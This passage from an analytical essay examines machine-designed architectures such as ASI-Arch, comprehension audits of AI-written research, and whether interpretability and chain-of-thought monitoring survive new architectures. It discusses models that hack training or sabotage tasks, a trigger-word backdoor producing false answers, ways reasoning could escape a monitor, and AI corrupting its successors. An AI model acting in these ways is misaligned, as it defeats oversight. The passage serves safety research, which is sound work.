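The other four finalists are variations on this design that differ mainly in what happens when a gate shuts off a route completely. HierGateNet guarantees every route a learned minimum share. ContentSharpRouter learns how strongly each gate should favor some routes over others. AdaMultiPathGateNet combines a small minimum share with a penalty on gates that send everything to one route. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each route an independent gate, so opening one does not close another. The great majority of the 105 selected designs have "gate", "router" or "fusion" in their names, and some share both a name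 and a similar structure, so the designs represent fewer than 105 separate ideas.

A specialist can read all this without difficulty, although one minor detail in the code could mislead. Liu and colleagues' published prompts require every design to keep the class name DeltaNet, no matter how much the design differs from the original.

### Whether the stated motivations are true

Flint hoped people could one day automate design by building systems that produce both a thing and a helpful story about it. ASI-Arch appears to do this, since each architecture comes with a written motivation. Readers can easily judge whether a motivation is simple, but it is harder to judge whether it is accurate. The way ASI-Arch produces its motivations gives several reasons to doubt their accuracy.

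In the paper's description, the motivation comes before the code, but the agent's instructions are to implement its changes and "only then provide the motivation". The motivations could still be true, because a language model may work from an idea that it writes down later. But the instructions also require a solid theoretical justification for every change, so the agent would have to supply a theory even if it had only guessed.

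The check for repetition adds another pressure because it compares motivations, not code. If a motivation is too similar to an earlier one, the agent gets a prompt with a suggestion to look to fields such as thermodynamics, quantum theory and topology, and an instruction to avoid the earlier wording in the new design's name. The agent can satisfy this by finding a new idea or by describing an old one differently. The large number of gated designs suggests that agents fairly often redescribed old ideas. Other agents may also repair the code after the motivation is written, though they are instructed to preserve the original idea.

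Liu and colleagues include two descriptions of a design called HybridGateFlow that illustrate the problem. In the first, the agent presents it as hierarchical gating with rich statistics that improves extraction and reasoning. In the second, plainer description, the design adds a short convolution, a long convolution and an unchanged copy to DeltaNet's output, and uses simple statistics to weight them. An engineer can check every part of the second description against the code, but only experiments could support the claim about reasoning.

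ASI-Arch's Analyzer is supposed to supply that support, but the small networks' benchmark scores are hardly better than guesswork. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the reference scores in the Analyzer's instructions are 50.4% for DeltaNet and 45.6% for Gated DeltaNet, where guessing gives 50%. Yet under those instructions, the Analyzer must describe such results as changes in abilities, not as raw scores, and explain the precise mechanism behind improvements and losses. It must also avoid unsupported speculation, which is hard to do while following the other instructions.

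The finalists' results don't show which design's rationale is right either. FusionGatedFIRNet is based on the idea that making routes compete for a fixed total is harmful, whereas PathGateFusionNet makes them compete twice. In the 2025 test, the five finalists' average scores were within about a third of a point of each other, and at 1.3 billion parameters FusionGatedFIRNet came first. If competition between routes mattered much, these two designs' scores should have differed by more. Perhaps the extra routes help and the details of the gates don't matter, or perhaps larger networks do a little better.

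People understand the specification of these designs well. They also have a proposed rationale for each design, which may be right, wrong or irrelevant. The paper does not examine what the trained networks compute.

### What an ablation would settle

Flint gives a small example of how someone can discover that a sensible explanation is false. While writing a script that used an online service, he kept getting an error code that normally means "access forbidden", so he assumed that something was wrong with his login and spent some time changing it. He then tried the script on projects that existed and projects that did not, and found that the service returned the code whenever a project did not exist.

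An ablation applies the same idea to a network. Researchers remove or replace one component, train the network again and see what changes. ASI-Arch's Analyzer only approximates this, because the related designs that it compares may differ in several ways at once. For PathGateFusionNet, a proper test would train at least these six networks under the same conditions:

- the full design
- DeltaNet
- DeltaNet enlarged to the same number of parameters
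- the full design with fixed, equal shares in place of learned gates
- the full design with one gate in place of two
- the full design without the long-range route

If the enlarged DeltaNet did as well as the full design, the design's advantage would come only from its size. If fixed shares did as well as learned ones, the routes would matter, but the account of intelligent routing would be false. Five runs of each network, with different random starting points, would show how much of any difference was luck. ASI-Arch's second stage took about 25 GPU-hours per network, so these 30 runs at the same scale would need about 750 GPU-hours, compared with 20,000 for the whole search.

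Removing one component at a time can still mislead researchers. PathGateFusionNet has an extra connection that always stays open, and several related designs guarantee each route a minimum share. Suppose a design with both safeguards scores 48.5%, and that it scores 48.4% with either one removed but 47.0% with both removed. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, when the design needs at least one of them. Researchers also have to test removing such components together.

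People also learn more about a component by adding it to other designs, as Real and colleagues did with fragments of their evolved learning programs. The revised account of ASI-Arch includes a related comparison, using modified versions of three other language models that have a fixed-size memory. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA was the weakest of the three before the changes. An explanation of why the changes help would also have to explain why they helped GLA so much more than the others.

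Even a clean ablation shows only that a component matters. It can't show that PathGateFusionNet's gates settle a conflict between local and global reasoning, which is the stated motivation for the design. The code alone can't confirm this either, because it is a claim about how the trained network works. To test it, researchers would have to record the gates' values in the trained network. If the explanation is right, the share of the long-range route should rise at tokens whose prediction depends on distant text, and forcing it down should harm those predictions more than others.

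## Whether people still understand the research

Testing the rationale for one design, as in the PathGateFusionNet example, takes dozens of training runs and someone's close attention. ASI-Arch produced 1,773 designs. If an engineer spent two hours reading each one and judging its stated motivation, the job would take nearly two working years. People can therefore lose track of AI research even if they could understand every piece of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't follow. This danger applies to code, data and experiments of every kind, even when no new architectures are involved.

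### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures on how much code AI writes. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged, or added to its production code, in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People typed less than 20%, because the remainder includes code that other software generated. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Together, these figures mean that for every line an engineer merged in 2024, an engineer now merges at least six written by Claude. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates productivity, but the count is a reasonable measure of how much there is to read. Google and OpenAI also report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and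 colleagues.

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Automated review can preserve some control by catching errors that people missed, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the system works.

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of its research and development. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's part in each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the share of the work that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and none of it was fully automated. Leading means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects and approves.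 Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require that person to understand the result.

The 26% is approximate. Claude made the ratings, which matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring program flags about 100,000 of their transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, for signs of misalignment and similar problems. Further filters pass about 50 of these to human reviewers. The reviewers therefore see at most about one transcript in a million, though researchers may also read the work of their own agents.

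### Whether the pace has doubled

Faster research leaves people less time to understand each advance. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up to at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, and in the card for Haiku 5.5 it estimated 1.7 times.

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a higher estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From that guess, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that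 AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. On these central estimates AI alone had not doubled Anthropic's pace, but METR's range is wide enough that it may have.

Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In informal polls in October, employees said they were working up to 12 times as fast with the newest model, but METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report.

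### People who have stopped reading

Some researchers say they no longer follow the details. In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues quote, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that researchers there are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," he added. An OpenAI researcher who posts on X as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

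These are the impressions of three people, one of them pseudonymous. The two from OpenAI describe a change in how people work but don't show that any particular error passed review. They do show that people at a leading laboratory can approve work without understanding it. When the original authors rejected the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations, they could draw on months of their own work on the same questions, whereas someone who has read only another model's summary knows much less about the research they are judging.

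### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

A randomised experiment offers better evidence on whether people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors in it and explaining the ideas behind the library.

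The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average ($p=0.010$). Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

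Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write the code scored 39% on average. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. The groups were tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions.

The study is also limited as a guide to AI laboratories because it lasted about an hour, used an old model and tested people on a library that was new to them. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

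Other trials suggest that the loss is avoidable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate results but lowered later results without AI, mainly for people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Someone who wants to understand can therefore use AI to learn faster, but an engineer with eight times as much code to merge has a strong reason to ask only for the solution.

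### Twice the comments on four times the code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in the public record of open-source AI projects. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can review and comment on before merging it. The group compared pull requests from the first quarter of 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026, in 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They excluded 42 prolific accounts from the main comparison. Signs of AI authorship, such as a coding tool's signature, appeared in about 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace.

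| Merged changes | Share with a human review | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| All, first quarter of 2024 | about 78% | 3.96 |
| No detected AI use, June 2026 | 79% | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use, June 2026 | 71% | 1.44 |

People still reviewed most changes, but left less than half as many comments per line. The gap in review rates between the last two rows disappears when repositories with more regular contributors are given more weight.

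In the monthly figures behind the table, the total number of comments roughly doubled between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the amount of reviewed code rose more than fourfold. The number of repositories in the sample also more than doubled. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 630, but comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.14, so larger changes account for about two thirds of the drop in comments per line.

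We would expect this pattern if people understood less because they had more code to review, but it doesn't prove that this happened. A reviewer may fully understand a clean change and have no comments. The line counts include software-generated files, which nobody needs to read closely, and automated reviewers may now make comments that people used to make. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, and acknowledge that open-source projects differ from the leading laboratories' private work.

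A more direct measure would be how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, proposes this in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, where he warns that engineers could become "rubber stamps".

### Examining the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to auditors. The auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the training procedure, and study its code and records. They then call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, who are responsible for the whole contribution even if agents did nearly all of it. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and lasts about 90 minutes. Participants may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose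 answers. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, someone in the group must be able to answer questions.

| Aspect of the work | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| The system's design, the behaviour of its code, the research process | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| The trained model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than is usual in the industry |

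If the group fails, it must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause every release that depends on it, including internal ones. Both restrictions last until the auditors confirm that someone has learned what was missing. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The group can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no penalty, so they have less reason to bluff.

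A fictional example by Bodkin and colleagues, written with the help of a Claude model, shows what such a meeting might reveal. A team has software that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The team leader explains the scoring well, but when asked about training runs that stop early, he says the software leaves them out. In fact, the code gives them the median score of the other runs, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed all its changes.

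In a second example, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result, reports only the new figures and can't justify leaving out the first run. His team passes the audit because he knows what he did and can discuss the flaw. The audit tests whether people understand their work, and people who understand it can still draw the wrong conclusion. A team that adopted one of ASI-Arch's designs could pass by explaining the code and admitting that nobody had run the ablations.

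The last row of the table also limits the audits to the specification and part of the rationale, exempting the workings of the trained network. The standard for those workings is relative, so it would fall if the whole industry came to understand its models less well.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine everything, so they have to sample. Suppose a fraction $f$ of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose $n$ of them at random. The chance that every one passes is $(1-f)^n$. To have a probability $p$ of finding at least one failure, they need

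$$n=\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

audits, rounded up. If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want 99% certainty, this gives $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.75\approx16.01$, so they need 17 audits. If 10% would fail they need 44, and if 5% would fail they need 90.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that an audit never misses one. If auditors spotted only half of the real failures, the effective rate would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and 17 audits would have about a 90% chance of finding one. If only 1% of contributions would fail, a 99% chance of finding a failure would take 459 audits. Random sampling is therefore good at revealing a widespread loss of understanding but likely to miss a rare gap in a critical system. To find rare gaps, auditors would have to rely on warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers' comments have dwindled.

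### Cost, rehearsal and tools nobody can explain

Audits take time from people with scarce skills. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take about 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. That is little for a large company, but the 459 audits in the last example would take over 20,000 auditor hours at the same rate. A delayed release could hurt the company more. A company competing closely with others would be tempted to weaken the audits, and auditors who depend on its cooperation might be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues think that mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company doesn't choose would be the strongest protection.

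People might also rehearse, so auditors would give little notice and ask follow-up questions that are hard to prepare for. A group that studied enough at the last minute to answer them would have learned how its system works, though too late for that knowledge to have informed its approval. Hidden use of AI may be harder to prevent. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of participants used AI when they were not supposed to, the second time despite explicit warnings. Those participants were online workers whose screens nobody could record, so hidden use should be less common in a supervised meeting. No laboratory has yet tried the audits. Even if everyone passed a trial, that could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit fails to detect what they don't understand.

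A more basic objection is that engineers already rely on things they can't explain. Few programmers could describe how a compiler turns their code into instructions for a chip, but other people can, and decades of use have shown where compilers go wrong. An AI-written component that went into use last week has neither advantage. Bodkin and colleagues would keep the requirement for human understanding unless a developer can present a strong safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe even if people don't understand it.

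The objection is harder to answer for neural networks, because companies release them even though nobody can fully explain them. The exemption for a model's internals is a concession on this point.

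## Whether safety methods survive a change of architecture

Developers who release networks that nobody can fully explain rely on checks of the finished system. Some of these checks work on any architecture, but others work only because of how current language models process text.

A behavioural test needs only inputs and outputs, so a tester can give a system and its successor the same programming tasks and record what each does, however different the two are inside. Limits on access don't depend on the architecture either, because engineers impose them on the computers around the neural network. A system with no internet connection can't send an email, whatever its architecture. A new architecture affects such limits only indirectly, if it makes the system capable enough to find a way around them.

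| Check | What it relies on | What a new architecture could change |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Inputs and outputs | Nothing in the method, but old results no longer apply |
| Limits on access | Control of the surrounding computers | Nothing in the method |
| Interpretability tools | Knowing where information passes through the network | The tools may need rebuilding |
| Reading written reasoning | Long reasoning having to pass through text | The text may disappear |

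Researchers have tested the interpretability tools directly, by trying them on networks for which nobody had developed them.

### Transformer tools on recurrent networks

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers have mostly studied those. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models with a fixed-size memory, like DeltaNet's. People designed both, but Mamba appeared in 2023, after most interpretability tools had been developed, so it is a fair test of how well those tools work on a new architecture.

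Both kinds of network have a residual stream, a running list of numbers $h$ for each token, to which every layer $\ell$ adds its result:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The function $F$ differs greatly between a transformer and Mamba. A tool that only reads or changes $h$ can ignore the difference.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several such tools. One was steering, which pushes a model towards a behaviour. Researchers average the model's internal values over examples of the behaviour and over examples of its opposite, then add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. Across seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or expressing a wish to survive, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a comparable transformer. Some behaviours hardly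 changed in either model. Another tool, the tuned lens, estimates what a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these early predictions improve steadily from layer to layer.

A test for hidden knowledge is more directly relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to the models' internal values on easy questions without Bob, then used it to recover the true answers to hard questions with Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one version of the probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. A detector for the switch to false answers scored 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on the transformer. The researchers deliberately trained the models to give these false answers and tied them to a keyword, so they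 were probably easier to detect than falsehoods that develop during ordinary training.

Unlike Paulo and colleagues, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a circuit, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, they gave the model a text that names three friends and then describes two of them giving a necklace to someone. The model had to supply the third name. The researchers also ran the model on altered names, copied some of the resulting internal values into the original run, and looked for places where this changed the answer. They found that layer 39 of 48 was essential.

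The method carried over, but the experiments needed some changes. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention. Mamba has two routes, its memory and a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had to block both. They also found that the convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one position forward, though they don't know why. Someone who looked for the name at its own position, as would be natural with a transformer, would look in the wrong place.

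In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found the same delay in a different circuit, which predicts "B" after an "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Transformers and Mamba use essentially the same algorithm for this, but Mamba stores the information one token late.

Wang and colleagues' main comparison used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a word ending. For every feature in Pythia, a small transformer, they looked for the Mamba feature with the most similar pattern of activity over a million tokens. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. Two copies of Pythia with different random starting points reached only 0.76, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation very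 little. When the group compared individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity, so how similar two networks appear depends on the method used to compare them.

Simple features, such as one for a single punctuation mark, matched more closely than complex ones. A feature for something like deception would presumably be complex.

A newer comparison reports near-perfect agreement, but on weaker evidence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) classify 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a Pythia feature. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. No pair scored above 0.41, and the group chose 0.35 as the threshold for alignment after seeing the range of results. Two unrelated features that were each active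 on 55% of tokens would pass with a score of 0.38. Sparse features should be active much less often than that, but the group left a baseline from random pairs to future work, so the 99.98% is weak evidence that the two models' features agree.

### Tools that researchers had to rebuild

Some tools for studying transformers can't be applied directly to recurrent networks. Researchers often inspect a transformer's attention heads, for example, but Mamba has none. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) calculated a rough equivalent from Mamba's internal parameters and used it to look for bottlenecks, where too much information passes through too few channels. They found one in layer 20, and amplifying the values there improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. This is encouraging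 evidence for the diagnosis because the group tested it by intervening. But the selection covered 668 of Mamba's 768 subspaces, so the result reveals little about what any one of them does.

The memory itself needed a new kind of autoencoder. Ordinary autoencoder features are lists of numbers, like the residual stream. Gated DeltaNet, like DeltaNet, writes a grid of numbers to its memory at each token, and a list can't replace a grid. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) therefore built features with the same shape as the model's own writes.

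Young tested the features by substitution in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Astra edited in the MIT experiment. At a position where a feature was active, Young replaced the model's write with the feature and measured how much the model's final prediction changed. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, it changed less than when Young deleted the write without replacing it. A version for Mamba-2, whose writes have a different shape, succeeded in 88.1% of 2,500 cases. A version for RWKV-7 did no better than chance.

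However, deletion is a weak baseline, because deleting every write in the main group of features raised the model's prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token. Other results did not carry over at all. Young derived a formula for Gated DeltaNet to predict how a change in memory will affect the next word. It fitted the measurements almost perfectly there, but on Mamba-2 it was less accurate than always predicting the average. Edits to Mamba-2's memory also failed to change what the model wrote in 3,600 trials. Even in a larger Qwen model with the same kind of memory as Gated DeltaNet, results on the substitution test fell to chance.

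None of these studies examined a machine-designed architecture, but their results suggest what would happen with ASI-Arch's designs. Those designs keep DeltaNet's inputs and type of output, so tools that read the residual stream between layers would probably still work. Inside a layer, an engineer would have to adapt Young's method to each altered memory. In PathGateFusionNet, the adapted method would still miss the three routes that bypass the memory.

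Such adaptation takes time. Mamba-2 was released in 2024, and Young's tool for its memory followed in May 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still reports "varying success" in transferring tools beyond transformers and treats which findings depend on architecture as an open question. Researchers can keep up if developers adopt a new architecture every few years. They could fall behind if research loops made adoption much more frequent, even if they could adapt their tools to each design given enough time.

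### Why a transformer has to write things down

Developers can use another program to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models exploit flaws in their training or sabotage a task, their chains of thought often reveal it, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

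For hard problems, the text is part of the computation. A transformer produces it in a cycle:

1. The latest token enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers.
2. Each layer adds its result. It can also draw on what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens.
3. The top layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one.
4. That token enters the bottom layer, and the cycle starts again.

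Information in the network moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so what layer 20 computes can reach layer 5 only by influencing the choice of a token. If each layer performs one step, a model with 32 layers can take at most 32 consecutive steps before it has to write a token. A calculation with 100 consecutive steps therefore needs at least four passes through the network, linked by three written tokens.

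Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conclude that sufficiently difficult reasoning must pass through the text the model writes. People may still not be able to understand that text. A model could give words private meanings, though training on human writing makes it use ordinary language by default. It could also keep the incriminating part of its reasoning inside the network and write down only the harmless part. Further training could make the text less readable even if the architecture stays the same.

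The argument applies to transformers. A recurrent memory like Mamba's adds another way for information to pass from token to token within a layer, but it sends nothing from upper layers back to lower ones.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the need to choose a word at every step. If $h_t$ is the top layer's output and $x_{t+1}$ the next input, the two procedures are

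$$\text{written: } x_{t+1}=E(\text{token chosen from } h_t)\qquad\quad \text{internal: } x_{t+1}=h_t$$

where $E$ looks up the list of numbers for a token. In the internal version, the output goes straight back to the bottom layer. The model repeats this for a stretch, which *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) calls a "continuous thought", and then returns to ordinary text.

A model can pass much more information from one step to the next as a list of numbers than as a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A list of 2,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 32,000 bits, although a network would use only part of this capacity. The model no longer has to reduce its intermediate results to single words, but this leaves a monitor with no words to read.

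Recurrent-depth models, also known as looped transformers, reach a similar result by reusing layers. The network turns the text so far into an internal representation $e$, then applies the same block of layers $R$ to an internal state $s$ again and again:

$$s_{i+1}=R(s_i,e)$$

A block of four layers that runs 32 times gives the model 128 consecutive steps before it produces a token. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) explains that the model can do more computation on a hard problem without writing more text.

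People may be able to recover some of this reasoning from the network's internal values. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Huginn-3.5B, a recurrent-depth model, represents the intermediate results of a calculation in its internal state before the final answer, as written working would show them. They found only limited evidence that it does, and their results depended heavily on which layer they examined and how they decoded it.

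Later work is somewhat more hopeful. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that in many looped models, the internal state settles into a regular cycle, and each loop goes through much the same stages as a whole ordinary transformer. Researchers could then reuse what they know about those stages. *Step-resolved data attribution* also describes tracing a repetitive internal computation to a simple circuit that people can follow. Both findings concern the structure of the computation, but a monitor that has to catch a plan to deceive someone needs access to the content in time to intervene.

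### Why a search would not keep the text

A search for new architectures can discard readable reasoning if the score doesn't reward it. Suppose a program scores designs by their accuracy in percentage points, minus one point for every ten seconds of computing. One design writes out its reasoning, gets 80% of answers right and takes 30 seconds, so it scores 77. Another reasons internally, gets 79% right and takes five seconds, so it scores 78.5. The search keeps the second design, although it is less accurate and people can't read its reasoning.

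This differs from the unmeasured side effects of earlier searches, such as weaker security, because producing the text takes time. Any search that rewards speed therefore directly favors designs that produce less of it.

For now, AI systems that design architectures may keep written reasoning because it works better. Lu and colleagues found that running Huginn's loop more times brought only marginal gains and left it well behind models that write out their reasoning, so a search in 2025 that included both kinds of design would probably have kept the writing. That advantage would disappear once a person or an AI agent found a way to make internal reasoning work as well.

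Developers could measure how readable a model's reasoning is and include that in the search's score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate whether people can follow the text and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. But a search that optimised these ratings might produce networks whose text reads well but has little to do with how they got their answers. Korbak and colleagues warn about a similar effect when developers train a model's reasoning directly. They suggest that developers weigh a new architecture's benefits against the loss of readable reasoning, and publish their decision if they release the model.

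Some plans for demonstrating safety depend on that decision. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires either that future systems keep producing reasoning a monitor can check, or that a second model translate their internal reasoning into text. The translation would need separate evidence of its accuracy, because a fluent account of internal values can be false, as Claude's description of a satellite-image classifier was.

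### From one design to its successor

Suppose developers show that a 32-layer transformer can't plan a cyberattack without writing the plan down, and that their monitor catches written plans. A looped successor might give the same answers on every behavioural test, but the safety argument would fail because the new model could plan without writing anything down. Developers would have to gather the evidence again, some of which would require new tools. Even on an unchanged model, when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the individual features closely matched the earlier ones.

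The problem grows if AI systems design a long line of successors. Suppose that each handover preserves some safety property with probability $p$, that handovers are independent, and that a lost property never comes back. The chance that the property survives $n$ handovers is $p^n$. For a probability of 0.98 and 20 handovers, this gives

$$0.98^{20}\approx0.67$$

If each handover has a 2% risk of losing the property, the risk of losing it over 20 handovers is about one in three. For a 95% chance of keeping it through all 20, each handover would need about a 99.7% chance of preserving it.

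Independence is a doubtful assumption. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe self-improvement as a process in which each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". The answer changes a great deal with the form of the dependence:

| Assumption about the 20 handovers | Chance that the property survives |
|---|---|
| Each preserves it with probability 0.98, independently | 0.67 |
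| All use one method, which has a 98% chance of always working and otherwise fails | 0.98 |
| The probability per handover is either 1.00 or 0.96, and each is equally likely | 0.72 |
| The risk of loss starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each time | 0.30 |
| People notice and repair half of the losses at once | 0.82 |

If every handover relies on the same training method and tests, the handovers will tend to succeed or fail together. For a given average risk per handover, this makes the whole line of systems more likely to keep the property. But if the tests miss a fault once, they will probably miss it every time, in every line that uses them.

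The risk could also grow with each handover if each successor is harder to examine than the last. In the table's fourth row, it reaches 12% by the twentieth handover. If an AI deliberately corrupted its successors, which is the danger Ord described, people would find the loss hard to repair.

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. To be 95% confident that the rate was at least 98%, an observer would have to see 149 independent handovers in a row without a loss, and would have to be able to recognise a loss. People can recognise a loss of readable reasoning by reading the successor's transcripts, but a change in a system's aims may not show up in its behaviour until it meets a situation that the tests left out.

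## Ways to keep machine-made designs understandable and correctable

Having one AI system design the next would be safer if people could understand and repair each new system. Developers can work towards this by limiting what a search may propose, changing what it rewards, or deciding what evidence they need before they continue. Researchers have tried some of these ideas on small networks, but have only proposed others.

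### Limiting what a search may build

The simplest precaution is to give the search a list of parts that people understand, as DARTS did with its seven operations. An engineer can then read any design the search produces, but the search can't find good designs that need other parts. This loss was close to zero for image cells, since Wan and Ru's simple patterns did as well as the best searched cells. It was greater on AgentNAS's fluid-flow problem, where the search could use a lighter module only if a language model had put it on the list.

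A list keeps a mechanism out only if the search can't build it from the listed parts. AutoML-Zero's list had no derivatives, but the search assembled backpropagation anyway. Similarly, leaving multiplication off a list achieves nothing if the list includes adding, subtracting, squaring and dividing by four, because

$$ab=\frac{(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2}{4}$$

Developers who want to preserve a particular property may therefore have to restrict the wiring too. For example, they might want new models to still have to write down long calculations, as transformers do. Before a candidate is trained, software could check for any route from a higher layer to a lower one that bypasses the written tokens, and count how many consecutive steps the network can take per token. With a limit of 100 steps, a 32-layer transformer would pass, but a four-layer block that runs 32 times would fail. Developers could apply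 this rule without understanding the rest of the design. But the rule would also reject looped models that might be much better, which would put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors used them.

Developers have to enforce such a rule by testing the code. ASI-Arch's agents can write almost any program, and some of the limits on them are only prompt instructions, which a language model may fail to follow.

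### Putting a price on complexity

A search can also weigh simplicity against performance:

$$\text{score}=\text{performance}-k\times\text{complexity}$$

Imagine that design A gets 82% of answers right and has 40 parts, while design B gets 80% right and has 15.

| | $k=0$ | $k=0.05$ | $k=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
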